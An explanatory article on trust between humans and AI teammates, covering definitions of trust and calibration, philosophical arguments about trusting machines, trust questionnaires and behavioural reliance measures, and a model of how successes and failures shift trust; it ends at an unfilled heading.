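# Trust between humans and AI teammates: what builds it, whether shared values raise it, and how it is measured

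## What does it mean to trust an AI teammate?

Trust between humans and AI teammates is a topic in psychology, philosophy and human factors engineering (the study of how people work with machines). It covers when people are willing to depend on an AI system that works with them towards a shared goal, what makes them willing, and whether the system deserves their trust. Most of the vocabulary comes from older research on trust between colleagues and on how pilots and plant operators use automation.

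Suppose a rescue worker is searching a row of damaged buildings with a robot. The robot enters each building first, scans it for gas and fire, and recommends either putting on heavy protective gear or going in without it. The gear takes several minutes to put on, and someone inside may need help sooner. At the fourth building, the robot recommends going in without the gear. The worker can't check the scan, and if the recommendation is wrong, the worker ends up in hospital.

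### Vulnerability and the grounds for accepting it

The worker's willingness to walk in on the strength of that recommendation is trust. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. They had managers and employees in mind, but the definition spread well beyond the workplace. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, called it the most widely used and accepted definition. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 338 works on trust between people, took the same willingness as the common core of the field's many definitions. The definition needs little change for machines. Trust in an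 AI is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to its actions, based on expectations about its ability and intentions.

Trust requires being vulnerable to another party, so several things that look like trust don't qualify. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Employees can predict exactly how he will react, so they keep bad news from him. An employee may also cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any foul play, which removes the risk. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk, but he doesn't trust the rain, because the rain is not a party he can be vulnerable to. Philosophers still disagree about whether a robot is more like the colleague or the rain.

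In the 1995 model, people judge a possible trustee on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so the robot may be excellent at detecting gas but useless at telling whether a staircase will hold. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustee seems to want to do good to the person, apart from any profit in it. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor who helps a junior colleague without being required to or rewarded for it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person finds acceptable, so someone who consistently pursues profit at any cost has integrity only in the eyes of people who accept that principle.

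Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately. A highly skilled mentor with a spotless reputation may have no particular attachment to a junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confess mistakes to him. A kind mentor who knows nobody in the company can do real damage. Mayer and colleagues also proposed, for others to test, that the importance of each factor changes over time. Integrity should matter most early on, when a person can learn about it from third parties, and benevolence should matter more as the relationship develops. The model also includes propensity, a person's general readiness to trust others, which matters most before there is any evidence about the trustee.

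Shared values enter this model in two ways. Mayer and colleagues include an older idea, "value congruence", in integrity, because people are likely to accept principles they hold themselves. They also write that an employee who sees his own attitudes and preferences in a new supervisor will think that supervisor more benevolent. The theory therefore linked similarity to trust before anyone applied it to AI.

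### How trust, trustworthiness and reliance come apart

Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make the robot deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that authors use the word both for an attribute of the system and for a person's perception of that attribute. The two need separate names because the worker can be wrong about the robot. If heat damaged its sensor an hour ago and the worker doesn't know, he may trust the robot as much as he did this morning, even though it is no longer trustworthy.

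Reliance is what the worker does, such as following the robot's advice, delegating to it or leaving it unchecked. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that other factors also affect. An operator may trust an automated system but not use it because switching it on takes too much time or effort. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person takes a risk only if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. A worker who fully trusts a robot's advice that protective gear is unnecessary may still wear it because regulations require it. Another worker who distrusts the robot may go in without the gear because he can hear someone screaming. An observer who saw only their actions would misjudge how much each worker trusts the robot, which is one reason questionnaires and reliance scores can disagree.

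Lee and See define calibration as how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and undertrust, which they call "distrust", is trust that falls short of them. Both have done damage. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit they might have brought.

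Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how well the AI performs. If the robot's recommendations are right seven times in ten, a worker who expects them to be right nearly every time overtrusts it, and one who expects them to be right only half the time undertrusts it. Lee and See add two finer measures of fit. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes with the AI's capability. If the robot is right 95 per cent of the time in clear air and 60 per cent in smoke, but the worker trusts it almost equally in both, resolution is poor. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of the system at the right time, as when the worker trusts the robot's gas readings but ignores its reports about stairs.

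Calibrated trust differs from appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, case by case. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, say that confusing the two is common in the field. The robot that is right seven times in ten shows the difference. If the worker has no other information and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, his best policy is to follow the robot every time. He will then go wrong at three doors in ten, even though his trust is calibrated. To do better, he needs some way to tell when the robot is likely to be wrong.

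### A teammate, a tool, and a shared goal

A hand-held gas detector could also warn the worker, but nobody would call it a teammate. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) builds on criteria from O'Neill and colleagues. By those criteria, a human-AI team has at least one human and one autonomous machine agent, which work towards a shared objective and depend on each other's abilities to reach it. McGrath and colleagues add that the work must last beyond a single exchange, with each side responding to the other over time. The robot qualifies as a teammate. It picks its own path through a building, and it and the worker depend on each other because it can go where the air is poisonous but cannot carry anyone out.

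By these criteria, the word "teammate" describes a way of dividing work, but it suggests more. Human colleagues know that they are being judged and behave accordingly, and Lee and See point out that trust between people and machines has no such symmetry. Human colleagues can also share the blame. Mark Ryan, a philosopher whose case against trusting machines is discussed below, objects that talk of trust makes AI seem human and diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. His objection applies at least as well to "teammate". If the worker is burned, saying "his teammate let him down" leaves out the company that built the robot and the service that bought it. The criteria of O'Neill and colleagues withstand this objection because they don't require the machine to have feelings or moral standing, but a machine that meets them shouldn't be assumed to have either. Trust in the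 team as a whole is also different from trust in the machine, since a worker may trust the crew and its procedures while doubting the robot.

Teammates can also share a goal without sharing values. Values are priorities that guide choices across many situations, a goal is an outcome someone wants to bring about, and a preference is a ranking of the options at hand. The worker may value safety above speed, have the goal of searching ten buildings before dark, and prefer to wear the gear at this door.

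The robot's recommendation depends on how its designers weigh burns against lost time, as well as on how much danger it detects. Suppose the worker and the designers agree that there is a one in ten chance of fire behind the door, that putting on the gear takes five minutes, and that the gear would prevent any burn. If a burn is as bad as losing 100 minutes, going in without the gear has an expected loss of ten minutes, so the gear is worth putting on. If a burn is as bad as losing 30 minutes, the expected loss is three minutes, and the gear isn't worth putting on. The advice is opposite even though the goal and the estimate of danger are the same. A worker who hears only "go in without the gear" therefore cannot tell whether the robot found little danger or its designers gave little weight to burns, and this doubt would remain even if the robot detected fire perfectly.

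### Can anyone trust a machine, or only rely on it?

Judging a robot's ability is straightforward in principle, but judging its benevolence and integrity makes sense only if a robot can have them, and some philosophers think it cannot. Their argument usually begins with Annette Baier, who held that trusting people means relying on their goodwill rather than on their dependable habits. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) sets her view beside Russell Hardin's, which is that trust requires believing that the trustee's interests include one's own. The usual test is whether the trustee can betray the person who trusts it. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) distinguishes a trusted friend's failure, which harms the relationship as well as whatever the friend was supposed to do, from a ladder breaking, where the only harm is the fall.

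Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He disputes a proposal by the European Commission's High-level Expert Group on AI that people should be able to trust the technology itself as well as the people behind it. Ryan sorts theories of trust into three families. Rational accounts define trust as predicting that the other will come through, whatever the motive. Affective accounts add that the other must act out of goodwill. Normative accounts add instead that the other must be someone who ought to come through and is answerable for failing to. All three include confidence, competence and vulnerability, and Ryan grants that an AI can satisfy those. But it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible, so it fails the affective and normative accounts. It can meet only the rational account, which Ryan says describes reliance rather than trust.

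Ryan considered only narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, because he considered general AI still speculative. His conclusion therefore doesn't automatically cover general-purpose assistants, though his reasons probably apply to them too, unless someone can show that such an assistant has feelings or can be held responsible for what it does.

In *Trustworthy AI*, Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion (2024) take the opposite side. They argue that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations, and that obligations do not require a mind. A heart, for example, should pump blood because that is its function. An AI has functions too, and the more strongly it is disposed to carry them out as its design or selection intended, the more trustworthy it is. Kelp and Simion answer the point about betrayal with an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. If a colleague brings spare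 sandwiches to work every day, others can predict that he will bring them, but they have no right to feel betrayed on the day he doesn't. On this reading, trust, unlike reliance, depends on whether a person is entitled to expect something, and the worker is surely entitled to expect a correct scan from a scanning robot. They also note that people say they trust their car and distrust the neighbour's old wreck. This argument is weaker, because people also say they trust ropes and weather forecasts, and the everyday word may cover several different relations.

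The harder problem for this view is that a machine's function serves whoever assigned it. Critics raised the example of YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching and which might do so by promoting conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that the system would be trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing false beliefs. This reply is consistent, but the worker still needs to know what the robot is for, because a robot whose function is to clear buildings fast could be perfectly trustworthy at that, in their sense, and still get him burned.

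According to *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. Lee and See needed something engineers could use, so they replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was developed). They wrote that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. They put value congruence under purpose, which makes it a question about the designers' priorities. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) keeps the word "trust" but uses it in a broader sense than most philosophers allow, partly to stay close to everyday language. It grants that the critics are right about the risk of treating machines as people.

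The dispute affects how much shared values matter to trust. If Ryan is right, a robot that puts safety first has no concern for the worker, and its priorities matter to him only as evidence of what it will recommend. Knowing that its priorities differ from his would then be nearly as useful to him as sharing them. If he knows the robot gives little weight to burns, he can discount its all-clears and put on the gear whenever the scan is doubtful. Similar values would save him that correction and help him guess how the robot will handle a situation new to both of them, but they would give him no further reason to trust it. Kelp and Simion's view allows for a further reason, because if protecting the crew is part of the robot's function, it owes it to the worker to give burns due weight. A robot that risks burning him to save a few minutes has then failed him, even if he expected it to.

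None of this settles how people respond to AI teammates. The 1995 definition applies to any party that the person *perceives* as acting with a will of its own, and Lee and See report that people attribute motives to automation as it becomes more sophisticated, especially when it speaks. A worker might trust a robot more if it announces "your safety comes first", even if its advice is identical to that of a robot that announces nothing. Ryan would call the extra trust misplaced, but researchers could still measure it by holding the AI's performance constant and varying only the values it expresses. Even a clear effect would leave some room for argument, because a sensible person may treat expressed values as a clue to how the AI would perform in situations the experiment didn't test.

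## How is trust measured, and do the measures agree?

To find out whether a rescue worker trusts a robot more when it announces "your safety comes first," an experimenter can give him a questionnaire or watch whether he follows the robot's advice at the next door. Researchers have used both methods for decades, and people who score high on one often don't score high on the other.

### What the questionnaires contain

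Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used questionnaire in 2000. They looked for groups of words that people connect with trust in machines, and drew 12 statements from them. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", "The system has integrity" and "I am familiar with the system". Researchers usually reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12. Not all the statements measure trust, since a worker can be familiar with a robot without trusting it.

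Bonnie Muir's questionnaire is older and shorter. She based it on research on trust between couples and used it with people who ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators rated how predictable a machine was, how far they could count on it to do its job, how much faith they had that it would cope with future situations, and how much they trusted it overall.

Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire is easy to confuse with Jian's scale, which many researchers call the "Trust in Automation Scale". Körber separated trust from the factors that influence it. People rate the system's competence and predictability, and whether its developers are trustworthy and take users' well-being seriously. Other items cover familiarity and a general readiness to trust automation. Only two items concern trust in the system itself.

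Gulati, Sousa and Lamas built their Human-Computer Trust Scale around risk, competence and benevolence. For benevolence, people rate whether a system will act in their best interest and whether it is interested in understanding their needs and preferences.

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, covers moral qualities most fully. People rate a robot on single words, some about its performance, such as "reliable" and "skilled", and others about its character, such as "ethical", "sincere" and "benevolent". Anyone who thinks a word makes no sense for a robot can tick "does not fit" instead of choosing a number, so someone who agrees with Ryan that machines have no goodwill doesn't have to rate the robot zero on "benevolent".

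The choice of questionnaire can affect whether an experiment detects a change in trust. Suppose a robot's announcement improves a worker's opinion of its motives but not of its sensors. Perhaps two of his 12 ratings on Jian's scale will rise by a point each, raising his average by only 0.17, which is easy to miss. The same change would show clearly in his ratings of the robot on the moral words in Malle and Ullman's measure.

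### Do the questionnaires measure what they should?

Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension, and averaging all the items into one score depends on that assumption. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) tested it in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, an experiment in which 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated the systems. The trust items formed one group and the distrust items another, so a single dimension didn't fit the ratings. They argue that researchers should treat trust and distrust as separate and measure both.

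An average trust score can hide the difference between someone who feels little trust or distrust and someone who feels a lot of both. A worker who has just met the robot might give every distrust statement a 1 and every favourable statement a 2, because he has no reason to suspect the robot or depend on it. A colleague whom the robot has rescued twice and let down once might give all 12 statements a 5. Once the distrust ratings are reversed, their averages are 4.1 and 4.2.

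The two groups could also come from how the statements are worded. All the distrust statements are unfavourable to the machine and all the others are favourable, so people who read carelessly, or who tend to agree with any statement, will also produce two groups of ratings. The 12 items can't rule this out, because none of them expresses trust in negative words.

Gutzwiller and colleagues asked in 2019 whether Jian's scale is biased towards positive scores. The scoring alone slightly favours them. Someone who fully agrees with all 12 statements, even those that contradict each other, averages 4.5, and someone who fully disagrees with all 12 averages 3.5, though neither has expressed a coherent opinion of the machine. A sample of people who tend to agree with statements will therefore seem slightly more trusting than it is.

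The scale does respond to large differences between systems. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) gave 270 Americans a short description of a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app that had performed well or badly. In one of the bad versions, the assistant had recommended a phone plan with poor reception and too little data, and the customer was stuck with it for six months. Average trust was between 1.6 and 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that had performed well, a very large difference. A second study varied integrity instead, using a comparison site that put paying companies at the top of its list without telling the customer. The researchers concluded that the scale is valid for AI. They also produced a three-item version, because stopping people to rate 12 statements disrupts the work under study.

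However, these tests are easy to pass. A scale that can detect the effect of six months with a useless phone may still miss a change in the priorities an AI expresses. Jian's scale also seems to measure something closer to confidence in technology than to trust between colleagues. People who generally trust machines gave higher trust scores when the AI had performed well, but people who generally trust other people did not give higher scores to any of the three systems.

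Studies that compare trust scales have mixed results. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared a trust-in-automation scale, Malle and Ullman's measure, and a single question in a scenario about sorting Covid-19 patients by urgency, and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. But Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, found that two trust scales measure different things. Both results can be true, because scales that measure different things can still be equally sensitive to the same change.

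Researchers also alter the scales. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers Jian's scale, warns that changing parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undo its validation. A 2021 review cited by McGrath and colleagues identified 30 trust scales but found that researchers most often wrote their own questions instead of using a validated questionnaire, and in many cases asked just one. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes a scale meant to measure trust in medical instruments, but every item concerned either the health care provider or people's warm feelings about the provider.

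*Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) tested trust surveys in teams that include autonomous agents, because surveys designed for people or for automation may not capture what is specific to such teams. For example, none of Jian's 12 statements is about whether a machine hands over work at the right moment or warns a partner before it changes course. Separate scales measure trust in a whole team.

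### Watching what people do

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of decisions in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. It is also the easiest to misread, because a person can reach the same answer as the AI without relying on it. Researchers therefore often ask for an answer first, show the AI's answer, and let the person change their mind. They then measure switching, the share of decisions in which people change their first answer.

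When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight a person gives to advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the worker guesses that 20 people are in a building and the robot estimates 40, the gap is 20. If he then settles on 35, he has moved 15 of that 20, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means he adopted it completely.

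Delegation and intervention are other measures, suited to machines that act as well as advise. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) defines delegation as letting automation handle a task that the operator could do by hand, and intervention as overriding it or taking manual control. With alarms, two behaviors matter: whether people act when the alarm sounds and whether they relax when it is silent. False alarms make people slower to act on an alarm, while missed dangers make them less willing to relax, so a single score for "reliance" would mix up the two reactions.

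Checking is a subtler sign of trust. Two workers may both follow the robot, but if one of them reads the gas meter himself before going in, he is relying on the robot less. Researchers measure checking by tracking eye movements or counting how often people open the evidence behind a recommendation. Checking is harder to observe outside the laboratory. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines how people scrutinise chatbots in real conversations, notes that the records contain what users typed next but mostly leave out what they believed and later decided. If a user checks an answer in another window and doesn't mention it, the record looks the same as if he had accepted the answer without checking.

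Some researchers also measure heart rate, skin sweating or brain activity, mainly because these signals can be recorded continuously without interrupting the task. Ranes and colleagues left these measures out of their study because bodily arousal indicates stress better than trust, and the worker's pulse will rise outside a burning building whether or not he trusts the robot.

### Following the AI at the right moments

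None of these measures shows whether a person relied on the AI when they should have. Suppose Ann and Ben each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with the same AI. On each question, they give a first answer, see the AI's, and then give a final answer. Each person's first answer and the AI's are both right on 50 questions. Only the AI is right on 30, only the person on 10, and neither on the other 10. Alone, the AI would score 80 and each person would score 60.

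Ann and Ben each disagree with the AI on 40 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 30 of these, and the person is right on the other 10. Ann follows the AI on 24 of the 30 questions where it is right and on 6 of the 10 where it is wrong. Ben follows it on 28 of the 30 and 2 of the 10. Neither changes an answer that the AI agrees with. Both follow the AI in 30 of 40 disagreements, but Ann ends with 78 right answers and Ben with 86.

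Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios in 2023 that bring out the difference. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, describe both:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers the questions where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of them on which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the questions where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them on which the person kept the right answer.

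| | Ann | Ben | Someone who always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 78 | 86 | 80 |
| Final answers that match the AI's | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Disagreements in which the person followed the AI | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Relative AI reliance | 24/30 = 0.80 | 28/30 = 0.93 | 30/30 = 1 |
| Relative self-reliance | 4/10 = 0.40 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0/10 = 0 |

In this example, a person's score is 50, plus 30 times their relative AI reliance, plus 10 times their relative self-reliance. Someone who followed the AI at random in three out of four disagreements would have ratios of 0.75 and 0.25 and would average 75 right answers. Ann scored 78, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad, but she would have scored 80 by following the AI every time. She overrode it ten times and was right on only four of them. Ben also overrode it ten times but was right on eight,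 so he did better than the AI. A person improves on the AI only if more than half of their overrides are right.

Schemmer and colleagues wanted new ratios because an older approach counts every wrong AI answer that a person ends up giving as over-reliance. By that count, Ben over-relied on 12 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, or 60 per cent. But ten of those 12 were on the questions that everyone got wrong. Ben had the same wrong answer before he saw the AI's, so the AI can't have caused those errors. He initially disagreed with the AI's other ten wrong answers and switched to only two of them.

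The newer ratios are still far from universal. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance, ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. The ratios also require people to commit to a first answer, which may make them think harder than they would at work. They can also depend on very few decisions. If Ann had kept her first answer on two more questions, her relative self-reliance would have been 0.60 instead of 0.40.

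### How closely stated trust and reliance go together

A trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing whether people rely on automation. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected studies that had measured both trust and reliance. She accepted any trust questionnaire, but reliance had to be measured as actual use of the automation or agreement with it. The mean correlation was .15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2 per cent of the differences in reliance.

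The individual results range from −.23 to .71, and the highest comes from an experiment with six people. Weighting each correlation in her table by its number of participants gives a mean just above .16, so the small studies aren't responsible for the low figure. The true figure may be lower, because one study reported the value of its significant correlation but not that of a nonsignificant one. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) likewise concludes that more trusting people don't necessarily depend more on automation.

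These correlations compare different people, so they don't show whether the same person relies on a machine more as their trust in it grows. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, trust and reliance usually rose and fell together, though Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. An experimenter who improves an AI and sees trust ratings jump can therefore expect reliance to rise too, but by less.

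Patton found a somewhat stronger link between trust and monitoring. People who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with a mean correlation of −.31. She suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, but her figure comes from only three correlations, two from a study of 35 people and one from a study of six. She left out another study, in which people who trusted the automation more clicked *more* to see extra information, because clicking and then working through new information takes more effort than a glance. That is a fair reason, but a measure is hard to use if its direction changes with the effort involved.

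Most of the automation in Patton's review was simple by current standards, and results with newer systems vary. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with an AI, people who reported more trust also followed the AI's advice more often, with a correlation of .425. But the paper reports negative correlations within each of its three conditions, which differed in the explanation people received. Both results can be true only if the conditions differed widely in average trust and in how often people followed the advice, and in that case the overall correlation is weak evidence about individuals. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the same figures but calls the ratings "subjective reliance", an example of how loosely the field uses its labels.

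*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants rated an unhelpful assistant at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61 per cent of the final trials. In another experiment in the same paper, with human advisers, participants' estimates of how often each adviser was wrong matched the advisers' records to some extent, but their reliability ratings and behaviour did not. Researchers may therefore learn more about whether trust is calibrated by asking "how often is it wrong?" than by asking "how reliable is it?".

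People's ratings of their own trust sometimes match their behaviour. In an experiment by Hartzler, a researcher at the defence and training company CAE USA, people rated their trust as they worked, and behaviour that suggested high trust was more common when they reported high trust. The two may have matched because they were measured only moments apart, whereas many experimenters ask about trust once, at the end.

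### Why people rely on machines they distrust

Self-confidence is one reason for the gap. A worker who rates his trust in a robot at 6 out of 10 will probably use it if he rates his confidence in himself at 4, and ignore it if he rates himself at 8. In Patton's own experiments, people managing a simulated warehouse or looking for hostile ships used automation more when their trust in it was high compared with their confidence in themselves. A questionnaire about the machine doesn't measure that self-confidence. Earlier research also found that people's self-confidence was a poor guide to how good they were at the task.

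A heavy workload can make people accept help they would otherwise refuse. Ranes and colleagues had 17 military aviators handle four tasks at once in a simulator, with automation available for each. The aviators were more likely to accept the automation's prompts when their workload was high, but their trust ratings did not predict any measured use of the automation. A sample of 17 could easily miss a correlation as small as Patton's average, so this is weak evidence that trust has no effect. But in one study that Patton reviewed, people under a heavier workload trusted the automation less yet also checked it less, presumably because they had no attention to spare.

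Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust can guide whether people depend on automation only if they have a clear choice and depending on it carries some risk. If a wrong answer has no consequences, people may follow an AI out of curiosity or to get home sooner. They may also have no real choice, as when a worker whose own gas detector is broken has to go by a robot's readings, however little he trusts them.

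People may also rely on AI they don't trust because the alternative is unpleasant. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI, citing made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less. The paper attributes this to social barriers that keep students from approaching experts but not from using AI. More trust in experts wouldn't remove those barriers, and a student's daily use of a chatbot doesn't show that the student trusts it.

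The kind of trust a questionnaire measures also matters. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a decision, talked to a chatbot and then decided again. Of the several kinds of trust measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted reliance, and the effect was modest (standardised coefficient .21). A chatbot that seems caring or honest might therefore score well on a moral trust scale without people relying on it more.

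Changing what people believe about a machine doesn't necessarily change how they use it. In a 1994 experiment that Mehrotra and colleagues describe in their review, information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability more accurately but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

### Two ratings from the same person

Some studies find a much closer link between trust and reliance because they measure both with questionnaires. *When To Seek Help* (2024) reports that people's reliance ratings rise by 0.63 points for each one-point rise in their trust ratings. McGrath and colleagues asked participants whether they would follow the AI's recommendation. A statistical model that included trust scores accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in these intentions, compared with 2 per cent of the variation in actual behaviour in Patton's review.

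Part of the difference arises because people don't always do what they intend. Another part is common-method bias, which arises when two measures share a source of error. Someone who is in a good mood, tends to agree with statements, or wants to look consistent will mark both "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" a little higher. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) adds social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

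A simple model gives a sense of the size of the problem. Suppose that a share *m* of the variation in each of two ratings comes from such habits and moods, and the rest comes from the person's real opinions, which correlate at *r*. If habits and moods have nothing to do with those opinions, then

observed correlation = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

If *m* is 0.2 and the opinions are unrelated, the ratings still correlate at .20, which is higher than Patton's average correlation between trust and reliance. If the opinions correlate at .30 and *m* is still 0.2, the ratings correlate at .44.

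This problem especially affects research on shared values. An experimenter may ask people on the same page whether an AI shares their values and whether they trust it. Some questionnaires also overlap in content. The Human-Computer Trust Scale includes an item on whether a system is interested in understanding the user's needs and preferences, which is close to what the separate Perceived Value Alignment Scale is meant to measure. Two such scales would correlate partly because they measure the same thing. Asking the two sets of questions on different days reduces the effect of mood, but not of a lasting tendency to agree with questionnaire statements. Researchers can avoid relying on ratings for both shared values and trust by measuring trust through behaviour or by randomly assigning the values the AI expresses.

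### Who takes part, and what they stand to lose

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, but participants in many experiments have very little to lose. Those in the study by McGrath and colleagues only read about the phone plan and didn't have to live with it, so their ratings may reflect how well they expected the assistant to perform more than any willingness to depend on it. Raees and Papangelis found similar problems in studies that do measure behaviour. Twenty of their 22 experiments used lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one. In almost half, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. A crowd worker may accept a doubtful answer just to finish the task, not because they trust the AI.

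Students are easy for universities to recruit, but they differ from people whose work depends on a machine. Lyons, who studied fighter pilots working with drone swarms, argues in PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that researchers should test theories of trust in realistic settings and without student samples wherever possible. But trained pilots are scarce. Ranes and colleagues studied 17 aviators, who were the right people for the question but too few for the study to detect a small effect.

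Most experiments also end within about an hour, but a person may work with the same AI for years. *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human-AI interactions*, a dissertation that includes studies over several sessions, found that people became more tolerant of an AI's errors as they grew familiar with it. A single session would have captured only their initial reaction.

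## How do an AI's successes and failures change trust?

A worker who has followed a robot through 50 buildings knows how often its advice was right, while a colleague who first saw it this morning can judge it only by its looks and reputation. How much their trust should differ depends on how much performance affects trust compared with other factors, and on how much one more success or failure changes an existing opinion.

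### Performance compared with everything else

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, Schaefer and colleagues (2016) pooled earlier research to see what trust depends on most. They drew 164 comparisons between two groups or conditions from 30 studies, and 63 correlations from 16 studies. They sorted the influences into features of the automation, the person and the setting.

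Features of the automation correlated with trust much more strongly than characteristics of the person did (.41 against .16, or about 17 per cent of the variation in trust against 3 per cent). In experimental comparisons, their effects were almost equal, at 0.53 and 0.49 standard deviations. Those effects depend on how strongly the experimenter varied each factor. For example, comparing a nearly perfect detector with a very poor one will show a large effect of reliability. Neither result shows that a fixed share of trust depends on the machine. Schaefer and colleagues found too few results on the setting to calculate its effect.

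McGrath and colleagues describe two meta-analyses. In 2011, Hancock and colleagues concluded that trust in robots depended mainly on the robot and very little on the person or the setting. In 2021, Kaplan and colleagues found that all three mattered for trust in AI. The stronger influences included the person's expertise and culture, the level of risk, how long the team had worked together, and the AI's reliability. People may judge AI differently from robots, but the 2011 conclusion about settings probably also reflects a lack of evidence, since Schaefer and colleagues still had too little five years later.

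Averages like these treat each influence on trust separately, but the effect of one can depend on another. In Bailey's experiments (*Human or machine*, 2025), making an AI teammate more human-like could raise trust, but the effect depended on how reliable the AI was. Bailey warns that human-like cues on an unreliable system can lead to overtrust.

### A model that counts successes and failures

Meta-analyses show what trust depends on, but not how it changes from one decision to the next. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that does this with two running totals, one for good experiences (α) and one for bad ones (β). Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, use a version that works as follows:

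α = α₀ + v_s × number of successes

β = β₀ + v_f × number of failures

expected trust = α ÷ (α + β)

The starting totals α₀ and β₀ represent a person's opinion of the AI before the first meeting. The weights v_s and v_f set how much each success and each failure counts. Researchers estimate all four numbers separately for each person. The two totals define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each level of trust between 0 and 1 is, and the formula gives the average of that distribution.

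Suppose a worker starts with α and β both at 10, counts each success as 2 and counts each failure as 5. (These values are invented.)

| What the worker has seen | α | β | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Five successes | 20 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Four successes and one failure | 18 | 15 | 0.55 |
| Ten successes and one failure | 30 | 15 | 0.67 |

One failure in the first five buildings eliminates most of the trust this worker would have gained, and the robot needs six more successes to bring his trust to the level it would have reached without the failure. Each success or failure also changes trust less as the totals grow. A success raises trust from 0.50 to 0.55 when both totals are 10, but only to 0.505 when both are 100.

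The weights determine whether trust ends up calibrated. If a robot is right in a share *p* of cases, then after many cases expected trust approaches

*p* × v_s ÷ (*p* × v_s + (1 − *p*) × v_f)

The robot from the first section is right seven times in ten, but this worker's trust in it settles at 0.48. If the worker gave successes and failures equal weight, trust would settle at 0.70, which matches the robot's success rate. A person who weights failures more heavily can therefore still undertrust a machine after watching it for years.

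### Success according to whom?

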